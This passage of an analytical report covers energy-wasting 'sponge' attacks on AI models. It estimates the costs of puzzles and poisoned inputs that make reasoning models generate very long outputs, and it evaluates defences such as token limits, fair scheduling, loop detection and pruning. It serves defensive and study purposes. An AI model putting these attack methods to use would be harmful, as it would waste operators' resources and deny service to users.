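| Qwen 3 32B, conversation, busy server | 0.15 | GPU, measured |
| Qwen 3 32B, long reasoning, busy server | 0.31 | GPU, measured |
| 70-billion-parameter model | 0.22 | GPU, calculated |
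| Mistral 7B, eight requests at once | 0.55 | GPU, measured |
| Mistral 7B, one request | 3.9 | GPU, measured |
| Gemma 3 12B, small board | 3.7 | Whole board, measured |
| Commercial cloud models | 7.2 | Server and building, estimated |

The highest figure comes from *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026), which took it from the literature and applied it to three commercial models without measuring any of them. The 0.22 figure is probably too low. The simple method behind it gives about 240 joules for a request with 500 input and 500 output tokens, while Vartziotis and colleagues' fuller formula gives 615 joules, which is within 5% of a published measurement.

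Carbon intensity varies even more. Johnson cites a comparison in which the same computation caused up to 30 times as many emissions in Estonia as in Quebec. He also cites Google's figures for a median text prompt, 0.24 watt-hours and 0.03 grams of CO2-equivalent, which work out to 125 grams per kilowatt-hour. The calculations below use that value and an assumed 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, a round number for a grid that still burns a good deal of coal and gas. A reasoning answer from Qwen 3 32B that uses 2,192 joules in the GPU needs 0.91 watt-hours in total and causes between 0.11 and 0.37 grams of emissions.

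### A million sponge sentences

The following totals are rough calculations from the published measurements and do not appear in any published study. Each assumes that the service answers every request in full and never reuses a stored answer.

On a graphics card, the WMT18 translator used 28.39 joules on an ordinary sentence and 874.86 on a sponge example. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so for a million sentences the card would use

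$$\frac{28.39 \times 10^6}{3.6 \times 10^6} \approx 7.9 \text{ kWh} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{874.86 \times 10^6}{3.6 \times 10^6} \approx 243 \text{ kWh}$$

At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the attack would raise the electricity bill for a million translations from about 80 cents to $24.

The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, tracks how much electricity the world's data centres use. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts it at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). Adding 1% would take 4.85 terawatt-hours a year, or 13.3 million kilowatt-hours a day. Each sponge sentence adds 0.000235 kilowatt-hours to what an ordinary one would have used, so the attackers would have to send

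$$\frac{13.3 \times 10^6}{0.000235} \approx 57 \text{ billion}$$

sentences a day. This compares the energy of a graphics card with the electricity of whole data centres. With the multiplier of 1.5, the number falls to about 38 billion. OpenAI reported a billion ChatGPT messages a day in December 2024, according to *TokWatt*.

At 7.25 seconds per sponge sentence, the victims would also need nearly five million of these graphics cards running around the clock to process 57 billion sentences a day. Any real service would slow down severely or start rejecting requests long before reaching that load. If the attack did continue for a year, the extra 4.85 terawatt-hours would cause about 0.6 million tonnes of emissions at 125 grams per kilowatt-hour, or 1.9 million at 400.

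### The same sum for a reasoning model

Liu and colleagues' puzzles made ten models generate 18,759 tokens on average, compared with 1,158 for short factual questions. We assume that each puzzle replaces one factual question, and we ignore the energy for reading the prompts because they are short.

The lowest of the three estimates below uses the multiplier of 1.5 and the rates for Qwen 3 32B, which are 0.31 joules per token for the puzzle and 0.15 for the factual question. The highest uses 7.2 joules for every token, a figure that already includes the building's energy use.

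The middle estimate comes from a Microsoft study and doesn't depend on the puzzles' token counts. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025), Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues modelled very large language models on H100 servers. They estimated a median of 0.31 watt-hours for a typical query and 3.91 for one 15 times as long, a difference of 3.6 watt-hours. Half of their estimates for the long query fell between 2.15 and 7.05 watt-hours.

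| Estimate | Extra energy per request | Extra for a million requests | Requests a day to add 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.37 Wh | 2,370 kWh | 5.6 billion |
| Middle | 3.6 Wh | 3,600 kWh | 3.7 billion |
| High | 35.2 Wh | 35,200 kWh | 380 million |

At 400 grams of emissions per kilowatt-hour, a million requests would cause about 0.9 to 14 tonnes. Some models would fall below this range. Chung and colleagues tested a version of Qwen 3 that has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. The 32-billion-parameter version needed 3.56 times as much energy per token.

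Oviedo and colleagues also estimated that a service with a billion queries a day would use 0.7 gigawatt-hours a day, rising to 1.7 if a tenth of the queries were long. The first total is more than a billion times the median of 0.31 watt-hours per query, presumably because the most demanding queries raise the average. If all the long queries were hostile, these 100 million queries a day would more than double the service's electricity use but add less than 0.1% to the world total for data centres.

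### Why a large multiple can waste little energy

The 31-fold increase for the WMT18 translator, a 2018 model, started from a very small amount. A sponge sentence used 0.24 watt-hours in the graphics card, the same amount Google reports for a median text prompt to its chatbot, though Google's figure covers more equipment.

The share of hostile requests matters as much as the multiple. If a fraction $h$ of all requests is hostile and each uses $r$ times the normal energy, the total rises by

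$$h \times (r - 1)$$

With $r = 31$, an attacker who sends one request in every ten thousand raises the service's energy use by 0.3%. One request in a hundred would raise it by 30%.

Estimates of joules per request also go out of date quickly. Enlit, a trade publication, reports the IEA's finding that the power used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. This rate probably applies to a fixed task, since newer models are often used for longer tasks.

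Wasting even a small amount of energy can do serious harm to a battery-powered device. On the small board, Gemma 3 12B used 943 joules to generate 256 tokens, so a 50-watt-hour battery would run out after at most 191 responses. An attack that made each response use ten times as much energy would reduce that to 19. The attacker can waste at most 50 watt-hours per charge, or half a cent's worth of electricity, but the owner loses the use of the device. The fixed pattern that makes a spiking network use more energy would waste only about 7 watt-hours in a year, but that is enough to noticeably shorten the life of a small battery.

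Location matters for the same reason. Raising the demand of all the world's data centres by 1% would add an average of about 550 megawatts, spread over many grids. A single large AI site can draw more than 100 megawatts, which the IEA compares to the consumption of 100,000 households. By the middle estimate, raising one site's demand by 10 megawatts would take about 2.8 million hostile reasoning requests an hour, or nearly 800 a second, and the site would need enough idle machines to process them. This is far fewer requests than the billions a day in the table. The extra 10 megawatts would be under 0.02% of the average power of the world's data centres, but the local grid would have to supply all of it.

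### Electricity the server would have used anyway

All these totals use the average energy per token for each hostile request. The extra energy a request uses can be much smaller, because a GPU that is already generating text for other users has to read the model's weights anyway.

Chkir and colleagues' measurements allow a rough calculation. Mistral 7B used 3.93 joules per token when it handled one request with a short prompt, and 0.547 joules per token when it handled eight together. Generating one token for each of the eight requests therefore took 4.38 joules. The other seven requests added

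$$\frac{8 \times 0.547 - 3.93}{7} \approx 0.06 \text{ J}$$

per token each, about a ninth of the average. The gap was smaller where the GPU had more stored text to read. For OPT-1.3B with 1,800-token prompts, each additional request added 0.44 joules per token, about 70% of the average of 0.62.

On a server with spare capacity, attackers might therefore need several times more requests than calculated earlier to waste the same amount of electricity. On a full server, a hostile request takes capacity that an ordinary request would have used. The GPU draws roughly the same power as before, so the damage is the ordinary work it doesn't do. If the operator switches on another machine to keep up, the attack also adds that machine's static power, and the extra energy per request can exceed the average.

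Such attacks could also add to the emissions from making hardware. An attack that lasts for months could lead an operator to buy more GPUs, though a single request would not.

### Comparison with ordinary waste

Many everyday decisions waste as much energy as an attack. Johnson tested software that shortens prompts to save computation. When the software cut prompts to 30% of their length, the average response from DeepSeek-Chat grew from 21 tokens to 798, and he estimates that energy use rose more than 22-fold. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini showed no such effect. He calculated energy from token counts with a formula that was off by about 40% on average in a preliminary test, but he counted the output tokens directly. Their unintended 38-fold increase is larger than most of the increases reported for attacks on language models.

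Energy use also depends on how operators run their servers. Chung and colleagues found that handling more requests together could cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had memory for 64 requests at a time on one H100 GPU. On two, it could handle 2,048, and the lowest achievable energy per token fell by 68%. An operator who kept to one GPU would use about three times as much energy for every user.

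Some legitimate tasks also need a lot of energy. Generating one short clip with the video generator HunyuanVideo used 1.16 million joules in the GPU, about as much as 200 of the hostile reasoning responses at 0.31 joules per token. *TokWatt* estimates that a day's use consisting of 20 short answers, three reasoning answers, a long document, two images and one agent task takes 176 watt-hours (range 70 to 444). The agent task accounts for 85% of this, or about 150 watt-hours, which is roughly the extra energy used by 40 hostile responses under the middle estimate. If a billion people used AI this much every day, they would need 64 terawatt-hours a year, 13 times the 4.85 terawatt-hours in the hypothetical attacks.

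Small savings on ordinary requests also add up. Suppose reasoning models gave a billion answers a day, with Qwen 3 32B's average length of 7,035 tokens. Shortening those answers by a tenth would save about 91,000 kilowatt-hours a day, as much as 39 million hostile responses would waste by the low estimate.

Ordinary growth in data centres' electricity demand is larger still. Demand rose by 17% in 2025, or about 70 terawatt-hours, according to IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. At an even pace, 25 days of growth added as much as the hypothetical attacks would.

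## Defences and what they cost in energy

*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* distinguishes between efficiency and security measures. An efficiency measure lowers the average resource use of ordinary requests, while a security measure has to limit the resources used by the most demanding request, even when an attacker is deliberately looking for it. For example, shortening every answer from a reasoning model by a tenth could save more electricity than a large attack would waste, but it would hardly hinder the attacker.

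Suppose a model's average response has 1,000 tokens and its longest possible response has 32,000. Training that lowers the average to 700 saves 30% of the tokens on ordinary requests, but an attacker can still trigger a 32,000-token response. Limiting responses to 8,000 tokens hardly changes the average but cuts the attacker's maximum by three-quarters. According to the survey, most published remedies for overthinking are efficiency measures designed for ordinary use.

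### A cut-off based on normal inputs

The simplest defence is a cut-off. Shumailov and colleagues proposed that, before releasing a model, operators measure how much time or energy natural inputs need and then set a threshold. Any input that exceeds it gets an error message.

On the simulated chip, the WMT18 translator used 1,624 millijoules on the average ordinary sentence, with a standard deviation of 353. A threshold three standard deviations above the average would be

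$$1{,}624 + 3 \times 353 = 2{,}683 \text{ mJ}$$

A sponge example that would have used 49,618 millijoules would stop at the cut-off, so the attacker could raise the energy for a request by a factor of 1.65 instead of 31. This is a calculation from the published averages, not a test of the cut-off.

Attacks are rarely so easy to separate from normal use. Honest requests to a reasoning model vary far more in the number of tokens they need than short translations do. In a made-up example, a server receives 1,000 requests: 900 easy questions that need 1,000 tokens each, 90 hard but honest ones that need 12,000, and 10 hostile ones that use 19,000. The 12,000 and 19,000 figures are close to the averages for competition maths problems and Liu and colleagues' puzzles, respectively. In the table, wasted tokens are those used on hostile requests or on honest ones that the server stops before they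 finish.

| Limit (tokens) | Honest requests stopped | Wasted on hostile requests | Wasted on honest requests | Total wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 190,000 | 0 | 190,000 |
| 15,000 | 0 | 150,000 | 0 | 150,000 |
| 10,000 | 90 | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 5,000 | 90 | 50,000 | 450,000 | 500,000 |

With a limit of 10,000, nine out of ten stopped requests are honest, and the server wastes about five times as many tokens as it would with no limit. The waste grows if the honest users try again. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a paper on weaknesses in language-model systems, recommends returning partial results with a summary when a request reaches its limit, which would preserve some of the work already done. It also recommends estimating a task's resource use in advance and asking the user to confirm if it is high.

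Wang and colleagues, who studied attacks on shared servers, doubt that strict length limits can last, because developers are moving towards models that handle a million tokens or more for tasks such as analysing a whole codebase. But most of the text in such a task is input, so a service can accept a long prompt and still limit the response, though the prompt will take up memory.

### Budgets counted in tokens

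A cut-off limits each request but not how many requests someone sends. Many services also limit the number of requests, but that number is a poor measure of energy use. A user allowed 100 requests a day could ask 100 short factual questions, using about 116,000 tokens, or send 100 of the puzzles, using nearly 1.9 million. If the daily limit were 116,000 tokens instead, the user could still ask all the factual questions but send only six puzzles. The token limit would also restrict a student with competition maths problems, who would get answers to only about nine a day.

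*Unvalidated Trust* recommends a rolling budget for each user or key, and limits on an agent's planning steps, retries and tool running time. *ThinkTrap* (2025), a paper on an attack that makes models reason at great length, suggests metering the computation for each request. A budget that counts only an agent's final answer would miss most of the computation, since the agent may reread its accumulated text at every step.

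These budgets can also shut out innocent users. If an agent reads a document containing a decoy, the decoy uses up the owner's budget, and the owner may be unable to use the service for the rest of the day. Budgets also do less to limit an attacker with many accounts, because each account has its own budget.

Token counts are also an imperfect measure of resource use. *Equinox* (2025), a paper on scheduling, points out that the same total number of tokens can lead to different delays and different levels of GPU use. A budget meant to limit energy would have to give more weight to tokens in long responses, since each one takes more energy.

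### Fair scheduling

A fixed budget refuses requests even when the server has nothing else to do. A fair scheduler makes heavy users wait only when other people need the server. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (2024) introduced one called the Virtual Token Counter. It keeps a running total of the tokens each customer has used, and the customer with the lowest total goes next. The total can count generated tokens more heavily than prompt tokens, which usually cost less:

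$$\text{cost} = w_{\text{in}} L_{\text{in}} + w_{\text{out}} G$$

where $L_{\text{in}}$ is the number of prompt tokens, $G$ the number of generated tokens, and $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ their weights. With weights of 1 and 2, a puzzle with 181 prompt tokens and 18,759 generated tokens adds 37,699 to the total. A factual question with a prompt of the same length and 1,158 generated tokens adds 2,497. If one customer always has puzzles waiting and another always has factual questions, the scheduler serves about 15 questions for every puzzle.

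*Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (2025) lists three guarantees such a scheduler should give. A customer who sends many requests gets no more than a fair share, nobody can save up unused service and later monopolise the server, and the server never leaves capacity idle just to enforce fairness. The last guarantee is good for efficiency, but fair scheduling therefore does little to save electricity, because the scheduler runs an attacker's requests at full speed when nobody else is waiting.

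In *ThinkTrap*'s evaluation, scheduling by resource use was highly effective at stopping hostile requests from monopolising the server, but it also delayed honest requests that needed long, uninterrupted responses. Bali and colleagues also point out that a fair share over time doesn't guarantee a short wait at any given moment. If the scheduler treats a whole response as one unit, it can control when the response finishes, but the first token may come late. If it treats each token separately, one late token delays all those after it.

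### Detecting loops and shortening reasoning

Some defences monitor the model while it runs. The 2026 survey describes RecurrentDetector, which stops a response when it finds repeating patterns in the model's internal values. This is suited to stopping attacks that trap a model in a loop. It is less likely to catch a hard puzzle or DRAINCODE's poisoned comments, which the attackers optimised to produce varied text. It might also cut off the response to an honest request for a long table of similar rows.

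Other methods end the reasoning once the model's predictions are certain enough. Miao and colleagues designed their attack to keep the predictions uncertain, so these methods might never end the reasoning. They tested three other defences on R1-7B. CCoT and CoD use prompts meant to shorten the reasoning, and PD³F makes the end-of-text token more likely. The table shows the results on school-level maths problems.

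| Condition | Average tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 424 | 99.4% |
| Attack, no defence | 13,346 | 70.4% |
| Attack, CCoT | 7,809 | 25.3% |
| Attack, PD³F | 6,698 | 55.9% |
| Attack, CoD | 5,088 | 34.6% |

Even the best of the three defences left responses 12 times as long as normal, and all three made the answers worse. The comparison doesn't include ordinary questions with the defences switched on, so it doesn't show how much they would affect honest users.

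### Pruning a poisoned model

These limits do not repair a model that someone has trained to waste energy on every input. Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues (2025), in *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI*, tried to repair such models by pruning, which removes individual weights or whole units from a finished network. Developers already prune networks to make them smaller, and here pruning is also meant to remove some of the extra activity that the poisoning created.

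The researchers trained small networks to recognise activities such as walking from the motion sensors in phones. They poisoned 10% or 100% of the training data, then pruned the networks by removing between 10% and 50% of the weights or units. Removing 10% of the units noticeably reduced energy use and delay, while accuracy stayed about the same. Heavier pruning lowered accuracy, especially when it removed whole units. Removing individual weights generally worked better.

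This is weak evidence that pruning reverses the attack. Pruning also reduced energy use in the clean networks, so some of the improvement was ordinary efficiency. Hasan and colleagues ran the tests on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, not on a wearable device. Such a card normally multiplies by an isolated zero weight as it would by any other number, so it is unclear why removing individual weights should save energy. The results appear only in graphs, and some readings are zero because the software could not register such small amounts of energy.

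### Designing for the worst case

An error message is little help when a self-driving car has to detect a pedestrian in time. For systems with such time limits, Shumailov and colleagues recommend designing for the worst case and adding a fallback. They cite draft safety standards under which a self-driving car that cannot interpret its surroundings slows to a stop in its lane and alerts the driver. An attacker could still stop the car, but this is much safer than letting it drive on without a working vision system.

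One way to make energy use predictable is to give up the shortcut that the attack exploits. ResNet-18 shows how expensive this can be. With zero-skipping, the simulated chip used 51.7 millijoules on a natural photograph, or 87.1% of what it would have used without zero-skipping. The full cost is therefore

$$\frac{51.7}{0.871} \approx 59.4 \text{ mJ}$$

Turning off zero-skipping would increase the energy used for every photograph by 15%, to avoid a 3% increase for the attacked ones. With zero-skipping on, the chip would use only 53.4 millijoules per image even if every input were a sponge image.

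The same comparison works for any shortcut. Let $E_n$ be the average energy for a normal input with the shortcut, $E_a$ the energy for an attacked input, and $E_0$ the energy for any input without the shortcut. Giving it up saves energy only if the share of attacked inputs, $h$, satisfies

$$h > \frac{E_0 - E_n}{E_a - E_n}$$

For ResNet-18 the right-hand side is about 4.75, or 475% of all inputs, which is impossible. An attack that only cancels the saving cannot make the shortcut a net loss unless the shortcut adds work of its own. Suppose a system uses 10 joules per input without a shortcut and an average of 3.3 joules with one, including 0.5 joules to check whether the shortcut applies. An attacked input then uses 10.5 joules, and removing the shortcut would save energy if more than 93% of inputs were hostile.

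It is usually better to keep the shortcut but choose a battery or buy machines as if the shortcut didn't exist. The system then uses less energy on normal days and can still cope with an attack. The operator pays for capacity that is often idle and for any static power it draws.

### The cost of adversarial training

Security measures also use energy when nobody is attacking. Adversarial training, one of the best-known defences against inputs that cause wrong answers, adds altered examples with their correct labels to the training data. The 2026 survey reports that a version of this training can also restore the speed of vision systems under attack.

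Creating the altered examples takes extra computation. A common method, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes an image in several small steps, each requiring a forward and backward pass through the network. With ten steps, each round of training needs about eleven passes instead of one. The developer does this extra computation once per trained model, not for every request.

In *Towards Sustainable SecureML*, Hasan, Shahid and Imteaj (2024) compared the carbon emissions of an ordinary network for recognising handwritten digits with those of an adversarially trained one. They ran both on a rented processor without a GPU and estimated emissions with CodeCarbon, a program that tracks the energy use of software. They attacked the networks with PGD and with Fast Gradient, a simpler method that changes the image in one step. The number $\varepsilon$ limits how much each pixel may change.

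| Fast Gradient, $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy, ordinary → trained against attacks | Emissions, ordinary → trained against attacks | Increase in emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83.7% → 95.1% | 0.096 → 0.137 g | 43% |
| 0.3 | 3.5% → 86.9% | 0.218 → 0.316 g | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.3% → 13.8% | 0.343 → 0.499 g | 45% |

For PGD with $\varepsilon$ between 0.1 and 0.3, the increase was 13 to 30%. The values in grams assume that the paper's emissions are in kilograms, which is consistent with its energy readings. The paper labels them as grams per kilowatt-hour, which is not a unit for an amount of emissions.

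The paper reports that energy use rose about tenfold as $\varepsilon$ increased. The defence can't account for this, because the ordinary network's energy use also rose steeply. Fast Gradient needs the same computation whatever the value of $\varepsilon$, yet the recorded time for the ordinary network grew by about 16.5 seconds with each step from 0.1 to 0.5. The tracker may have kept running from one test to the next. Both networks took less than three seconds when $\varepsilon$ was zero, which seems too short for training on that processor, so the figures may describe testing. If so, they are little help in estimating the carbon emissions from adversarial training.

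Hasan and colleagues also propose an index that divides the relative increase in emissions by the relative increase in accuracy under attack. It gives odd results when the ordinary network's accuracy is close to zero. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$ with Fast Gradient, accuracy rose 24-fold from a tiny starting value, which made the defence look extremely efficient. With PGD at 0.4, the ordinary network got nothing right and the defended one got 2% right. The relative improvement is then infinite, so the index should be zero, the best possible score, but the paper lists it as infinite and labels it "Eco-Critical", the worst category.

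### Detectors that run all the time

A detector that checks every request uses energy on legitimate ones too, and the most it can save is the energy that attacks would waste. In the earlier example, where one request in 10,000 is hostile and uses 31 times the normal energy, attacks waste 0.3% of the service's normal use. If each check takes more than 0.3% of a normal request's energy, the detector would use more electricity than the attacks would waste, though it might still be worth running to keep the service available.

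K C, Zamil and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Eco-Friendly Cybersecurity*, trained five models to find anomalies in 2,300 records of network traffic and tracked the emissions with CodeCarbon. Logistic regression, the simplest model, emitted 0.0001 grams of CO2-equivalent. XGBoost and a random forest, which both combine many decision trees, emitted 0.0025 and 0.0553 grams. Using fewer input features cut the random forest's emissions more than tenfold and slightly improved its accuracy.

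But the detectors hardly worked. They scored between 0.45 and 0.52 on a standard measure of how well a model separates normal from abnormal records, where guessing would score 0.5. Comparing the energy use of detectors means little unless they find attacks. The energy figures are also unreliable. Dividing the emissions for logistic regression by its reported energy gives more than three tonnes per kilowatt-hour, which is thousands of times too high. According to the abstract, the random forest and logistic regression used over 40% less energy than XGBoost, but in the results section the random forest emitted 22 times as much as XGBoost.

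### Patches for processor flaws

Fixing a flaw in a shortcut can raise energy use substantially, even if the attack has nothing to do with energy. Spectre, like the related attack Meltdown, can reveal secret data. *Sustaining Security and Safety in ICT* (Mühlberg, 2022) cites a study in which the Spectre patches raised energy use by up to 72%, depending on the application. The typical increase may be much smaller. The patches also slow machines down, so operators may have to add more of them.

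The extra energy is easier to justify for patches that stop secrets leaking than for turning off zero-skipping in ResNet-18, because a sponge image wastes only a small, limited amount of energy, while nobody can make a leaked password secret again. Mühlberg suggests reducing the data that needs protection, so that parts of some data centres could run without such patches. This would work only where the machines hold no other secrets, such as login keys.

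### Making visitors compute

Some websites defend themselves against crawlers with proof of work, which makes each visitor's computer solve a puzzle before the site shows a page. The open-source program Anubis is one tool for this. The browser tries different inputs to a hash function until the result starts with enough zeros, as in cryptocurrency mining. The site can check the answer with a single calculation.

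If the result has to start with $k$ zero bits, the browser needs $2^k$ attempts on average. Suppose $k$ is 16, and a laptop makes 100,000 attempts per second while drawing an extra 10 watts. The cost per visitor is then

$$\frac{2^{16}}{100{,}000} \times 10 \text{ W} \approx 0.66 \text{ s} \times 10 \text{ W} = 6.6 \text{ J}$$

or 1.8 kilowatt-hours for a million visitors. One person hardly notices the delay, while a crawler that has to solve a new puzzle for every page needs a week of computing for a million pages. If the site remembers visitors who have solved a puzzle, honest users pay less often, but so do crawlers that keep the same identity.

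Whether the barrier saves electricity overall depends on how many requests it blocks. If it blocks two-thirds of them, each remaining visitor's device uses 6.6 joules for every two requests the server avoids, so total energy use falls only if serving a request takes more than 3.3 joules. Serving a stored web page may well take less, in which case the barrier protects the server but visitors' devices use more electricity than the server saves. Slow phones take longest to solve the puzzle, and browsers that can't run the necessary code may be unable to load the site.

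Proof of work is a poor defence against energy-latency attacks because one request can cause so much work. A long reasoning response was estimated to use 2,800 to 5,800 joules in the GPU, so having to use 6.6 joules to trigger one would not deter an attacker. To make the attacker use as much energy as the server, the puzzle would have to keep the laptop busy for roughly five to ten minutes. The site has to set the puzzle before it knows how long the response will be, so someone with a simple question would have to wait just as long.

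## The arguments for treating sustainability as a security concern

Several researchers argue that sustainability is a security concern, even though security measures can harm the environment. Proof of work, for example, protects a website by making its visitors' computers use more electricity. The researchers give four reasons, each of which needs different evidence.

Mühlberg distinguishes safety from security. Safety means keeping the risk from known hazards, such as heat or human error, at an acceptable level, while security means withstanding deliberate attacks by an intelligent adversary. An argument for treating sustainability as a security concern in this sense should identify an adversary and explain how the adversary's actions harm the environment.

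| Argument | Adversary | What the adversary does | Immediate result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | An outsider who sends demanding inputs | Exhausts energy, power or time | The service slows down or stops |
| Environmental harm | Anyone who makes computers do extra work | Causes extra emissions | More climate change |
| Trustworthy data | Often the polluter | Distorts reported figures | Rules and taxes stop working |
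| Durability | Anyone who exploits an unpatched flaw | Makes old devices unsafe to use | Working hardware becomes waste |

### Exhausting the energy supply

The availability argument assumes that a service depends on a limited supply of energy, power or computing time, that some inputs use far more of it than the average input, and that operators plan around the average. If all three are true, the operator needs to limit worst-case energy use as well as keep the average low.

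The premises fit language models well because a model's response has no natural maximum length. They hardly fit an image classifier running on a zero-skipping chip, where sponge images raised energy use by only 3%.

A proven limit on a program's energy use can be hard to calculate precisely. *On the limitations of analysing worst-case dynamic energy of processing* (2016) examines small embedded processors, in which an instruction's energy use depends partly on the values it handles. Finding the exact worst case is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a practical time as programs grow. Suppose a program runs 1,000 instructions, each using between 0.9 and 1.1 nanojoules. Adding the maximums gives a safe limit of 1,100 nanojoules. The true worst case may be 1,030, because no single input pushes every instruction to its maximum, but proving this may take too long.

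The safe limit in this example is good enough for most purposes, and the paper accepts that the share of energy that depends on the data may be small. The paper's proof also has little to do with how long a language model keeps generating text. The operator can guarantee a limit on that without calculating it, by stopping the response after a set number of tokens.

The argument is sound, but it is about energy as a resource, not the environment. If the service ran entirely on wind power, an attack would do the same damage and the operator would need the same limit. An operator could also respond by buying twice as many GPUs, which would make the service harder to overload but would also increase manufacturing emissions.

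### Raising emissions on purpose

Hasan and colleagues, who measured the carbon emissions of adversarial training, suggest in one sentence that adversaries might design attacks to increase computation and thereby emissions. They did not test this idea, and the attacks in their experiment aimed to cause wrong answers. For it to describe a serious threat, four things have to be true:

- An attacker can make a system do extra computation.
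- The extra computation raises total emissions.
- Someone wants this to happen, or accepts it as a side effect.
- The increase is large enough to matter.

The experiments on language models support the first premise. The second premise usually holds, but there are exceptions. The European Union's emissions trading system caps emissions from the installations it covers, which need permits to emit. If the cap is fixed and companies use all their permits, extra demand for electricity raises the permit price and forces cuts elsewhere, so total emissions stay about the same.

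It is harder to find someone with a motive to attack a system in order to cause emissions. By the middle estimate for reasoning models, a million hostile requests would use 3,600 kilowatt-hours, which would cost the operator about $360. At 400 grams of emissions per kilowatt-hour, they would cause 1.44 tonnes. Assuming $200 of damage per tonne, the total is $288, spread over everyone in the world, including the attacker. Running up the operator's bill would be a better way to hurt the operator, and there are much easier ways to hurt the climate.

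Attackers have a more plausible motive if emissions have a price or affect a company's reputation. Hussain, McDaniel and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Sustainability in Data Centers*, describe how a malicious program could add read and write operations to another customer's job, so that the customer appears to emit more and pays more. They also suggest that attackers could use information about a competitor's footprint to blackmail it, or to push down its share price and profit from the fall.

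Suppose a company pays a penalty if it emits more than 1,000 tonnes in a year, and it is on course for 950. To push it to 1,010, a rival would have to add 60 tonnes, which by the same estimate would take about 42 million hostile requests. Forging a meter reading instead would require almost no computation. Hussain and colleagues call this kind of misreporting, which leaves actual emissions unchanged, a "carbon-exhaustion attack".

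Emissions as a side effect are easier to document. At 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, the server in the cryptojacking example would cause about 700 kilograms of extra emissions a year. But its owner already has good reasons to stop the theft, so the emissions would rarely change the owner's decision. The emissions might matter more to a government deciding how much effort to put into catching the thieves, because the rest of the world bears the climate damage.

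### Figures that people have reason to falsify

The trustworthy-data argument comes from a keynote at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security, a major research conference, in November 2022. McDaniel (2022), in *Sustainability is a Security Problem*, begins with the ways in which governments try to change behaviour. They can set a standard, such as the US requirement that new cars and light trucks average about 49 miles per gallon in model year 2026. They can charge for pollution, as London does when it makes drivers of dirtier vehicles pay £12.50 a day. They can also create a market in emission permits, as the EU has done. His argument then has three steps:

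1. All these measures need trustworthy information.
2. Economics and history show that many people will cheat, for example by misreporting.
3. All sustainability measures must therefore be modelled as systems under threat.

His main example is Volkswagen, which installed software with two modes on about 11 million cars. During an official test, the engine met the legal emissions limits. In normal driving, the software changed the fuel pressure, injection timing and exhaust gas recirculation, and the car emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the practice, but by then, according to Hussain and colleagues, the cars had been polluting for nearly a decade.

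In this example, the manufacturer was the adversary and the regulator needed protection, whereas computer security normally protects a system's owner from outsiders. The example also shows that tamper-proof data is not enough. The test equipment correctly measured what the engine emitted during the test, so a secure sensor in the laboratory would have recorded the same misleading figures. The regulator needed measurements from ordinary driving.

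McDaniel's requirements for the data cover this in part. In his account, the data must:

- be verifiable as to accuracy, source, time and place
- be complete and available on time
- be protected against alteration and removal
- be open to anyone who wants to check compliance
- reveal no private information, such as trade secrets or people's movements
- be fair to all communities, as must the effects of collecting and using it
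- not depend on trust in any single organisation

Some of these requirements conflict. Publishing a factory's hourly electricity use would help citizens check compliance, but it may also reveal the factory's production process to competitors. McDaniel acknowledges this conflict, and several of his five research challenges address it.

The first challenge is to collect data that others can verify. He suggests signing a report of each program's resource use with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the computer's other software can't alter. Another is to collect the data without exposing private details. For example, a regulator and a sensor could run a joint calculation that confirms compliance without revealing all the sensor's data.

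The remaining three challenges are private totals, public records and strategy. If three machines use 30, 45 and 20 kilowatt-hours and the permitted total is 100, a cryptographic proof could show that their total is below the limit without disclosing any individual figure. A public ledger would record measurements and the allocation and sale of carbon credits. The strategy challenge is to work out where an observer should place sensors and what rewards or penalties to offer when some participants cheat.

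McDaniel describes this as a game between the consumer of a resource, an observer and an adversary. A very simple version shows what is at stake. If cheating saves a company $g$, the chance of getting caught is $p$ and the fine is $F$, cheating pays when

$$g > pF$$

If a company can save $1 million by cheating, and the fine is $10 million with a 5% chance of getting caught, the expected fine is only $500,000, so a company that cares only about money will cheat. If better monitoring raises the chance to 15%, the expected fine becomes $1.5 million, which is more than the company would save.

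Hussain and colleagues apply the argument to data centres, where the operator, its business tenants, their users and even the regulator may have reason to cheat. An operator may claim to be carbon-neutral based on certificates whose effect nobody can check, or someone may tamper with the units that distribute power to the servers and record its use. False data can also cause real waste, for example by leading the operator to move work between machines unnecessarily. Hussain and colleagues propose directions for research but do not test a finished system, and they warn that current trusted execution environments may be unable to monitor programs that run outside them. A signed meter reading also would not show whether a forest elsewhere has absorbed the carbon that the company claims to have offset.

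This argument does not rely on energy-draining inputs such as sponge examples. McDaniel mentions energy budgets for programs and protection against amplification only in a closing list of other research areas.

Of the four arguments, this one has the clearest adversary and a documented case of large-scale harm, but its conclusion goes too far. McDaniel claims in the slides that sustainability without security is "doomed to fail". In the abstract for a talk a few months later, McDaniel (2023) limits the claim slightly to sustainability "in the large". But some measures need hardly any reporting. For example, switching off an idle server saves electricity whether or not anyone checks the meter.

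A tax on emissions can still work if companies cheat a little. If a company can hide 10% of its emissions and the tax is $100 a tonne, cutting one real tonne still saves it $90. If it can hide 95%, the saving falls to $5 and the company has little reason to cut emissions. The second step of the argument therefore requires an estimate of how much companies can hide, not just the claim that many will cheat. But Hussain and colleagues note that different methods of calculating data-centre energy use often give contradictory results.

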